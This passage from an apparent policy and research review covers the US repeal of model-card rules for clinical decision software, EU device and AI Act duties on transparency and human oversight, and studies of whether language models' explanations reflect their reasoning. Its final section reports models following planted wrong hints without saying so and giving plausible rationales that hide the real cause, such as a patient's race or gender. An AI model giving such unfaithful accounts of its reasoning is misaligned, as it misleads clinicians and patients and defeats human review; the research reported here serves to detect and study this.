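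This absence of evidence does not show that the cards went unused. The regulation required the software to let "a limited set of identified users" open the cards, but it did not require developers to report how often those users did so. Public data would therefore exist only if a developer or hospital had chosen to publish some. In the same proposal, ONC quoted test results from three large developers to show that clinicians used a different feature, which merges medication lists from other providers into the record. Epic's customers, for instance, had reconciled 66 million medications in 2024. ONC cited nothing comparable for the cards. Developers also had to run real-world tests of their decision-support features, but the cards' first year was not yet over when the proposal appeared on 29 December 2025.

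### The repeal and ONC's reasons

The repeal is part of a larger deregulatory rule, HTI-5. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. Decision support is one of the seven revised criteria, and it no longer includes the model cards or the risk-management duty. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the government's audit office, confirms that most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 and a few parts on 1 January 2027.

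*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports projected savings of $108.1 million a year. That estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not measure the burden of the model cards alone.

The repeal also affects tools other than AI. ONC deleted 13 attributes for simpler tools that apply published research or guidelines, the first of which was a citation of the source. With that citation, a clinician who doubts a reminder about a drug dose can look up the guideline behind it. The citation was probably the most useful item on ONC's lists for checking a recommendation about one patient, and it had little to do with the complaints about model cards.

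The decision was partly political. President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on safe AI that HTI-1 cited, and a new order directed agencies to review actions taken under the old one. ONC acknowledged that it had proposed the cards more than six months before the 2023 order, but said that its assumptions had matched that order's goals. It also gave four other reasons, and California answered each of them in a letter that Attorney General Rob Bonta signed in February 2026.

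| ONC's reason | Evidence in the proposal | California's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the cards | A letter from record developers, and no public sign of use | Health care providers told state investigators that they need clear information from vendors |
| The expected benefits have not appeared | No published research showing that hospitals evaluate or use AI better | Weak results are a reason to improve the cards |
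| Other AI companies escape the same duties | The developers' letter | Certified software is so common that its standards influence the whole industry |
| The duties hold back innovation | Reports from developers | Trusted information can speed up development and adoption |

The argument here relies heavily on the developers' letter. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health records, sent it in April 2025, about 15 weeks after the cards became mandatory. Its members had to write the cards, and when the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. The letter could still be accurate, and record developers may be the only people able to see how often anyone opens a screen in their software. But ONC could have asked them for those numbers, and the proposal contains none.

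The point about missing benefits is weaker. In 2024 ONC had estimated that the rule would save up to $3 billion over ten years in sepsis care alone, because hospitals would choose more accurate models. A hospital that read a card in early 2025 would have needed time to compare models, switch, and measure results, and a researcher would then have needed time to publish. Nobody could expect to see much of that by December. (The original estimate may have been far too optimistic as well, but one year of silence does not settle it.)

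ONC had a stronger argument about uneven treatment. Different requirements could apply to two identical sepsis models in the same hospital, depending on whether the record developer or an outside company supplied them. ONC admitted that it lacked the legal authority to fix this. California replied that a widely used certification raises expectations for everyone, which is plausible but does little for a hospital whose outside vendor sends no model card.

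In the final rule, ONC made a firmer claim about how little clinicians used the cards. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that ONC justified the repeal by saying that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety belongs to the FDA and to federal rules against discrimination. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that favours the repeal, adds that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost.

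The last reason Nonalgorithmic lists leaves a gap. Much of the decision support inside health records falls under the FDA's exemption. The anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or disability as inputs. The cards listed most of those inputs, so the repeal removes hospitals' guaranteed source for information they must still try to find.

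### The readers whom opponents had in mind

*Nonalgorithmic* reports that a large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards. Some argued that the cards had always been mainly for the people in a hospital who buy AI tools, approve them and investigate when something goes wrong, rather than for the clinician on a night shift.

California had direct evidence that hospitals lacked information about the commercial decision tools they used. In August 2022 the Attorney General began asking hospitals how they deal with racial and ethnic disparities in these tools. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally could not see how vendors had built their models, and said vendors treated important details as proprietary. Some had removed race from their data but had not checked whether this reduced bias. Because the inquiry predates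 the model cards, it shows a need for them but cannot show whether they helped.

California also cites the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition surveyed its members and received more than 150 responses, about 90% of which rated AI transparency as important. It also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente. The survey is weak evidence, because almost anyone will agree that transparency is important. No law required the health systems to use the cards, so their adoption is better evidence. ONC's supporters could fairly reply that a federal mandate is less necessary if large hospitals will adopt cards voluntarily.

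One of California's examples illustrates what a committee could do with a card. In 2019 researchers reported in *Science* that a widely used algorithm for selecting patients for intensive support was much less likely to choose Black patients. The algorithm used past health care costs as a measure of medical need, but Black patients tended to have lower costs than other patients with the same needs because they had less access to care. A federal card would have had to describe the tool's output. A committee member who read "predicted cost" on a tool sold for identifying the sickest patients might have asked, before anyone used it, whether cost was a good measure of need. A nurse looking at one patient's score could not have seen the pattern or changed the algorithm.

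This example also shows how much a model card's usefulness depends on the reader's skill. The card would not have labeled the problem as bias, and race need not have been among the inputs. A reader would have had to know why cost is a poor measure of need, and many hospitals have too few people who do. When the government asked the health sector in 2026 what it wanted from AI policy, the answers included support with governance and help evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

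### Failure or the wrong reader

Physicians rarely opened model cards during care, but this is weak evidence that the cards failed. A card describes the whole model, so a physician who has read it once has no reason to open it again at the next consultation. A physician who has never read it still benefits if a committee has used the card to reject a bad model.

But the government contributed to the confusion when its announcement of HTI-1 promised "clinical users" a baseline set of information about the algorithms they use. Some accounts of the repeal, including Pennic's, still describe the cards as a display for clinicians at the point of care. The regulation only required access for a limited set of users, whom a hospital could choose from its IT or quality staff, so anyone who checked whether clinicians had the information was likely to be disappointed.

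The wrong-reader argument is not enough on its own to justify the mandate. ONC's statement about missing evidence covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and it concerned the right outcomes, namely whether hospitals had removed an untested algorithm or tried one on their own data. California's letter does not describe any hospital that did either because of a federal card. Opponents of the repeal showed that governance teams wanted information, but not that the teams used what the rule gave them. Developers could also leave out external and local test results, so a committee that opened a card may have found little to act on.

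The evidence supports neither side's conclusion about the mandate. ONC repealed it without measuring its effect on the people best placed to use the cards, and its defenders did not measure that effect either. A fair test would have needed only modest data on which cards hospital committees opened, what they decided about each tool, and whether the tools they kept performed better than those they turned down.

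The government does hold such records for other AI. Medicare is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that clinician review raised the total to 84%. As Nonalgorithmic notes, the reviewers reversed more than half of what the AI had not approved. Human review therefore changed many outcomes, though a reversal does not prove that the AI made an error. ONC's case for ending the cards includes no comparable figures.

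The repeal also dropped the risk-management duty. ONC's most quoted reason for the repeal, the argument about readers, does not apply to this duty, because a developer can check a tool for unreliable results and fix it whether or not a nurse opens the model card. ONC's complaints about cost and uneven treatment do apply.

Hospitals can now try to get the same information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to request them again with every model update. A large health system can probably insist on this, but small and rural hospitals have less bargaining power. ONC accepted that concern elsewhere in HTI-5. It had planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after commenters warned that providers would otherwise have to verify these features themselves and that the smallest would struggle to get them into a contract.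 Gayed defends treating AI differently by arguing that federal rules should cover what buyers cannot easily verify. That standard strongly supports keeping the cards, because a hospital can check whether its software keeps an audit log far more easily than it can find out what data a vendor used to train a model.

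## European duties on transparency, human oversight and explanation

European law requires more than either of the US rules. Its requirements cover a medical device's instructions, the design of its AI, the training of the people who oversee it and, for certain decisions, an explanation to the patient. Much of this comes from the AI Act, adopted in 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed the act's main duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028. Until then, clinicians and patients depend mostly on older laws on medical devices and personal data.

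### From intended purpose to high-risk status

In the EU, as in the United States, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends first on what its developer says it is for. Under the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, software is a device if its developer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. The label, instructions, advertising and developer's clinical evaluation all count as evidence of that purpose. A general chatbot that its developer never presents as medical therefore tends to fall outside the MDR, even if many doctors consult it. EU guidance also excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches records.

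The next step is to assign a risk class: I (the lowest), IIa, IIb or III. Rule 11 of the MDR puts software in class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. All other software is class I, apart from some monitoring software. A language model that suggests diagnoses is therefore at least class IIa. On a literal reading, one that assesses chest pain belongs in class III, because missing a heart attack can be fatal.

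A device's class determines who checks it. Makers can certify most class I devices themselves, but a notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess devices in higher classes before sale. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) notes that only class I devices that are neither sterile nor used for measuring are exempt from this assessment.

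High-risk status under the AI Act also depends on that outside check. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law in the act's first annex, such as the MDR, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. Another law firm, Taylor Wessing, considers the matter settled for medical devices since lawmakers reached a political agreement in May 2026. Class I software that needs no notified body seems to fall outside the definition, although Osborne Clarke doubts that makers can use self-certification to avoid high-risk status.

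Europe has no counterpart to the FDA's exemption for software whose recommendations clinicians can review. A program that links every suggestion to a guideline is in the same class as one that gives no reasons, so a developer cannot avoid regulation by promising an explanation.

The AI Act's second route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. A system intended for one of them is usually high-risk whether or not it is a device. The list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes pricing health insurance and triaging emergency patients. According to Osborne Clarke, draft guidelines that the European Commission opened for consultation until July 2026 treat the two routes as cumulative, so a triage tool that is also a device must satisfy both.

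| Product | Likely status in the EU |
|---|---|
| Suggests diagnoses to a clinician | Device in class IIa or higher, and high-risk |
| Summarises a chart to inform treatment | Probably the same, if the maker presents it as an aid to diagnosis or treatment |
| Drafts a visit note without giving advice | Probably not a device |
| Ranks emergency patients without assessing them clinically | High-risk under Annex III |
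| Ranks emergency patients and gives clinical guidance on each | Probably high-risk by both routes |
| Summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits | An Annex III use, but exempt |

The exemption in the last row comes from the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples. The Commission reasons that the tool only summarises and that the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Like the FDA's independent-review condition, this reasoning assumes that the review happens. An official who reads the reports in full gains little from the summary, but relying on it instead means missing whatever it omits. The Commission also exempts a tool that summarises a conversation with an applicant, if the official was present and can check the result. This exemption is better justified because the official can compare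 the summary with what they remember, as a clinician can when checking a note soon after a visit.

Osborne Clarke reports that, under the draft guidelines, adding a clinician's review does not change a system's high-risk status under Annex III. This is compatible with exempting some tools, since those tools must also perform a narrow task. But it is hard to say when summarizing stops being a narrow task, because every summary requires judging what matters.

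### What device makers already have to tell users

The MDR requires instructions that describe the device's intended purpose, intended users and patients, its performance, and its remaining risks. The maker must write them in terms the intended user readily understands. For devices in classes I and IIa, the maker can omit the instructions if people can use the device safely without them.

These are facts about the product as a whole. The MDR does not specifically require software to explain an individual output, so it gives a cardiologist reading a summary no right to see which note a statement came from. It does require makers to reduce the risk of use errors, taking account of the user's training and working environment. A notified body could reasonably treat over-reliance on the software as a use error and ask what the maker has done about it. For class IIa and above, a notified body at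 least examines the product before sale, which doesn't happen under the FDA's exemption.

### What the AI Act will require of developers

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, sets out the duty to inform. Developers must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. A deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority, usually the hospital, whereas the MDR addresses its instructions to the "user", the individual who works with the device. The information the AI Act requires could therefore go to a hospital's AI committee, the readers whom defenders of the US model cards had in mind.

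Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Some of the items most useful for checking an output are required only conditionally. Developers must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", and its training data and performance for particular groups of people only "when appropriate". Article 13 is firmer on accuracy than the US rule was, because it doesn't let developers mark the figures as unavailable.

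A developer could argue that its language model has no real ability to explain itself, so there is nothing to describe. The general duty to make output interpretable would still apply, but it is unclear what that duty requires when the output is text that is easy to read but hard to verify.

Article 25, as amended by the Digital Omnibus, addresses licensed models, which were a difficulty for both US rules. It requires the developer of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs to comply. The Omnibus also added fines for breaking this duty. A company that sells a radiology summariser would have a legal basis for asking its supplier about training data, but the answer would not have to reach the radiologist.

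Human oversight is the subject of Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, developers must provide a high-risk system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and spot malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system.

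A physician can easily disregard or stop a language model that only produces text, but noticing that the text is wrong is harder. The AI Act's provision on automation bias requires only awareness of it, so a developer could display a warning that people tend to over-rely on AI and claim to have complied. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) ask whether the law should regulate the risk itself instead of mandating awareness of it. They also argue that the act's focus on developers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias, and they want technical standards to take account of research on how people work with AI.

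The first paragraph of Article 14 is more demanding than the list. It requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. An assessor could take this to require a test with known errors, or could accept a description of the override button. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch and does not mention measuring it, so how strictly the requirement is applied depends heavily on technical standards that are still overdue.

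### What the AI Act will require of hospitals

The European Commission's *Article 26* lists the duties of deployers, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk, it must inform the developer and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately and keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months.

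These duties cover some of the steps between a rule and a caught error that the US rules left to hospitals. They require that the reviewer has the power to override an output, and that dangerous faults are reported to someone who can fix them. But a physician who corrects a small error, such as the wrong grade for a valve disease, has probably not identified a "serious incident", and the developer might never hear of it.

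Article 26 doesn't mention time for oversight, though a regulator could interpret "support" to include it, and hospitals remain free to organise their own resources. A hospital could appoint a well-trained radiologist with full authority to override the software, then give them 200 reports a day to check. Logs might reveal the problem if they recorded how quickly the radiologist accepted each report, but Article 26 does not expressly require anyone to calculate those times.

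### When a patient can demand an explanation

Article 86 gives the person affected by a decision a right to an explanation, whereas Articles 13 and 14 serve the people who use the AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except for systems in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

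The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover medical devices that are high-risk only because of the MDR. A patient therefore has no such right if a diagnostic model misses their cancer and the physician follows its advice, but does if an emergency triage system puts them at the back of the queue, even when that system is also a medical device. The distinction has little to do with how badly a mistake could hurt someone. The related duty in Article 26 to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them has the same limit.

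The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, gives people an older right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, clarified what this right means.

The case began when an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain personal data equal weight. According to the Viennese court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was good, which contradicted the rating. An expert appointed by that court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the values it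 had assigned to her and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand either. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. A company might comply by telling the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. If it wants to protect a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that a country cannot make a general rule denying people access to trade secrets.

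The word "actually" in the ruling is the hardest part for a language model to satisfy. A plausible rationale that the model writes after giving its answer would meet it only if the rationale faithfully described how the model reached that answer. Changing the data is more promising. A hospital could run a patient's case several times with one fact altered and see whether the advice changes.

Most clinical advice falls outside this right because a clinician makes the final decision, but an earlier ruling makes that boundary less secure. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, reports that the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue that the same applies to a physician who accepts nearly everything the software proposes. If courts agreed, a hospital that accepted AI advice without real review might owe an explanation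 under this rule, while one with evidence of real review would not. That would give hospitals a sensible incentive to review the advice, but the argument extends a ruling about credit to medicine.

Neither right helps a clinician catch an error before it reaches the patient, though a later complaint may expose a fault, as an incident report can.

### Which duties apply now

The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, as GMP Publishing reported. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed that date by a year. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

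| Duty | Who must act | Position for medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| MDR instructions and safety requirements | Device maker | In force since May 2021 |
| GDPR right to information | Whoever controls the data, often the hospital | In force since May 2018, for fully automated decisions |
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Developer and hospital | In force since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
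| Transparency and oversight by design (Articles 13 and 14) | Developer | From 2 August 2028 |
| Oversight in use (Article 26) | Hospital | From 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | Hospital | Only if the device is also an Annex III system |

For Annex III systems, the high-risk duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect yet because the rules that define which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, and the Omnibus exempts operators of older systems until their design changes significantly.

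That exemption also covers devices. A developer that has lawfully sold even one unit before August 2028 can keep selling that device without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must still comply by August 2030. Developers of language-model products often replace the underlying model, and if that counts as a significant change, they will soon lose the exemption.

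The literacy duty is the only one of these AI Act provisions that clearly applies to hospitals' clinical AI today. It originally required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the new text, they must take measures to support AI literacy but are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level.

Medical devices were nearly exempted from the high-risk duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, published in December 2025, would have moved the MDR to another section of the AI Act's first annex. The high-risk requirements would then have applied to devices only if the Commission adopted further legislation, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments,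 agreed to leave devices where they were, according to the German law firm Gleiss Lutz. They did make the change for machinery. The trade association MedTech Europe noted in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that its members would remain under both the MDR and the AI Act, but said that it had recommended the delay to 2028.

The duties may still shrink before they apply. The Omnibus requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where device law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching parts of the AI Act. It can limit Articles 13 and 14, but not Articles 26 and 86, and any limit must preserve the overall level of protection. The MDR overlaps considerably with the AI Act on accuracy and risk management, but equivalence would be harder to claim for the provision on automation bias, which the MDR never mentions. The December 2025 proposal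 would also change how software is classified, and Osborne Clarke warned in June that this could alter which devices need a notified body. Because assessment by a notified body triggers high-risk status, a change to Rule 11 could remove some language models from Articles 13, 14 and 26 without any amendment to the AI Act.

Until those rules arrive, developers can use the European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), a set of questions and answers on how the two laws apply together, which the expert groups for medical devices and for AI issued jointly in June 2025. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026) summarises the main advice, which is that the AI Act does not change a device's class under the MDR and that makers can build the new requirements into their existing quality system and technical file. This should reduce duplicated paperwork, but it could also encourage makers to treat human oversight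 as just another documentation requirement.

Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act have not yet applied to any medical device, so nobody can have measured their effect. An experiment in a European hospital today can test whether an explanation helps clinicians, and a developer may choose to follow the Act early, but neither would show what happens once the duties are compulsory.

### What audits of European devices have found

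The MDR has been in force long enough for researchers to study what makers of certified AI publish about their products. Most of this work concerns radiology software that analyses images. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) checked the public documents for 14 class IIb radiology products against 55 questions about how each maker had developed and tested its product, what ethical issues it had considered and where users should be careful. A full answer earned one point and a partial answer earned half a point. The median score was 29.1% of the available points, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. The documents often lacked information about training data and limits on use.

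In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) examined 100 AI products with the CE mark, which allows a device to be sold in the EU. They found that 64 had no peer-reviewed study of how well they worked, and only 18 had evidence of a possible effect on clinical care. Most of the 100 had reached the market under the weaker directive that preceded the MDR. When the same group later examined 173 products, about two thirds had at least one peer-reviewed study. This is a clear improvement, but the researchers could not establish that the MDR caused it.

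Makers with poor public documentation may still have followed the rules. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implants and class III devices. For other software, makers give the instructions to users and the technical file to the notified body, and both may contain much more than the maker's website. The low scores therefore measure what a researcher, a patient or a hospital comparing products can find out independently. Article 13 might not raise them, because it requires developers to inform deployers but not to publish anything.

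## Whether a language model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer

The US and European rules all rely on developers supplying accurate information, which is not a safe assumption for a language model's account of its own reasoning. A model can write a fluent, medically sensible rationale that leaves out whatever decided the answer. If the answer is wrong, a physician who reads that rationale will not learn why. Cited sources often fail to support the whole claim, but a reader can discover this by opening them. Even a careful reading of a rationale does not reveal whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

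### Defining and measuring faithfulness

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn faithfulness into something measurable. They break a question down into concepts, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, and estimate two quantities for each one. The first is the concept's real effect. A second language model rewrites the question with that concept changed or removed and everything else left alone, and the researchers measure how far the model's answers shift. The second is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. For a single question:

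faithfulness = correlation, across concepts, between real effect and implied effect

A score near 1 means that the explanations cite the concepts that matter and leave out those that don't.

In their opening, non-medical example, Matton and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 100 times whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the woman, now the older candidate, 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to age, traits and skills, but never to gender. The researchers also found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave misleading explanations of which evidence had influenced their answers to medical questions.

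Finding the gender effect required repeated runs with altered inputs, because nobody could have detected it by reading one answer. A developer or a hospital's AI team can run such tests, but a physician with one patient in the room cannot.

Most studies of explanations in medicine use one of three tests.

| Test | Procedure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change an input | Alter one fact in the case and run the model again | The answer changes, but the explanation omits that fact |
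| Plant a hint | Add a wrong suggestion to the question | The model follows the suggestion, but its reasoning omits it |
| Check the source | Compare each claim with the passage cited for it | The passage does not support the claim |

Changing an input and planting a hint both test faithfulness. Checking a cited source tests only whether it supports the claim, so a citation can pass even if the passage had no effect on the model's answer.

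### Highlighted words

Many older clinical text classifiers used attention, a mechanism that weights each word in a note when the network combines the words into a prediction. Developers could colour the note by these weights, so a prediction of diabetes might appear with "insulin" highlighted.

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that such highlights could mislead. On several tasks, including some based on hospital notes, attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's influence, and very different weights could give almost the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false, and they proposed stricter tests. The dispute was not clearly resolved, but it gave developers good reason to test a highlight before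 asking clinicians to rely on it.

Much of this no longer applies to large language models. They have many layers, each with many sets of attention weights, and they write an answer one piece at a time, so there is no single set of weights to display. Hospitals that use a commercial model usually cannot see the weights. Mesinovic and colleagues consider highlighting unworkable for these models and suggest a "faithfulness metric" that might test whether a model's reasons for choosing a blood pressure drug agree with clinical guidelines. Such a test would be useful, but it would measure whether the reasons are medically sound, and a model can give sound reasons that had nothing to do with its choice.

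### A risk rating that changes with race

Researchers who can see inside a model now have other ways to look for what influences it. One is a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features that people can try to label. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, used this method on two small Google models from the Gemma 2 family. In each, they found a feature that became active when a hospital note described a patient as Black or African American, and also at references to cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

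They then gave the models 500 short accounts of hospital stays. For each one, the model had to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why. When the researchers artificially strengthened the feature, the models treated the patient as Black without any change to the account. The share of "yes" answers to the belligerence question rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature associated with white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively.

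In one case the smaller model first answered "no" on the grounds that nothing in the note suggested a risk. With the feature strengthened, it answered "yes" for the same note, citing the patient's high stress and anxiety and use of medication for a mental health condition. The researchers found no race-related word in any of the reasoning across the experiment.

A nurse who saw only the second answer would have little chance of catching the problem. If the note records stress and medication, every fact in the rationale is correct. But the rationale omits the real cause of the answer and gives other reasons that a careful clinician might accept.

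The models are small and old, and the researchers altered them from the inside, which may have a stronger effect than the word "Black" in a note would. But nothing else changed, so race must account for the difference. The Cedars-Sinai study that California cited had already found that stating a patient's race could change a model's treatment advice. Switching off the feature made the models less likely to invent case histories with stereotyped patients, but it did not reliably reduce bias in realistic tasks such as estimating risk from notes.

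Bias can also appear in an explanation when the answer stays the same, so a test that compares only the answers would miss it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that a model may add assumptions about one patient's lifestyle, pain or willingness to take medication, and that this language can affect how a clinician interprets the case or describes the patient in the record.

### Planted hints

A referral letter may name a likely diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. If a model relied on that diagnosis, a faithful rationale would show it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested this crudely on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" that pointed to a wrong option.

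| Model | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Fall in accuracy | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | Almost none |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 points | Almost none |

A model trained to follow instructions may treat a flat statement that an answer is correct as an instruction. Such a statement is not much like a colleague's opinion, and the models might resist a tentative suggestion more often. Their failure to disclose the hint is harder to excuse, because a reader who knew about it could have discounted the answer. Disclosing the hint did not make a model more resistant to it, since Claude followed the wrong hint about as often as the others.

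Newer models write a long reasoning trace before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether these traces mention hints planted in prompts. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. For DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 39%.

More recent models seem to mention hints more often in their reasoning traces, but not in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models on general and scientific questions and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, neither the trace nor the answer mentioned the hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the cases. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports an extreme gap for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which mentioned the hints in 93.0% of its traces and 0.0% of its answers.

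These percentages are rough. *Lie to Me* calculated them by searching for keywords, and its two methods of scoring overall faithfulness gave 69.7% and 82.6%. The questions also weren't clinical. But the gap between the trace and the answer matters for clinical products, because the rationale a physician sees is usually part of the answer. Many products hide the trace or show only a summary, so the physician may miss the one sentence that would have raised doubts.

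### Whether the written reasoning affects the answer

If a model worked out its answer through the reasoning it wrote, damaging that reasoning should make the answer less accurate. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested this with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They cut the reasoning short, deleted a step or replaced a decisive word, and then had the model continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original score. Across nine open models, the median score was 0.4 points lower when the models were asked for step-by-step reasoning than when they weren't.

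Xu and colleagues also edited the questions. One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B correctly chose acetazolamide. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer. They made similar edits to severity, negation, age and sex. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of these edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning.

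It is easy to read too much into that number. Two clinicians reviewed a sample of 197 edited questions and left the original answer defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. And if a detail had no effect on the answer, a rationale that omits it is faithful by Matton and colleagues' definition. The more telling cases are those in which the answer did change. By subtraction from the published figures, these were about a fifth of the total, and in roughly 85% of them the reasoning did not mention the edit. (Some came from Meditron-7B, a medical model whose output often broke down.)

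Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", a weaker charge than calling it unfaithful. Their tests indicate that the reasoning does not drive the answer, but they do not show that it misdescribes how the model reached that answer. Most of the models were small, and all the questions were multiple choice, where a model may recognise the right option immediately. A model might rely more on the written steps in a complicated case with no options to choose from.

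Afolabi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger commercial models. They had each model quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because exam cases usually contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, and a physician missing one of them would often reach the same conclusion.

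### How well citations support medical claims

A language model can produce a citation from memory, as it does any other text, or take one from a document supplied by a search. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes how that search usually works in retrieval-augmented generation. Developers divide guidelines or other texts into short chunks and convert each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each question, the model receives the chunks closest to it in meaning. If the texts are a patient's notes and test results, the citation can link to a passage in the chart.

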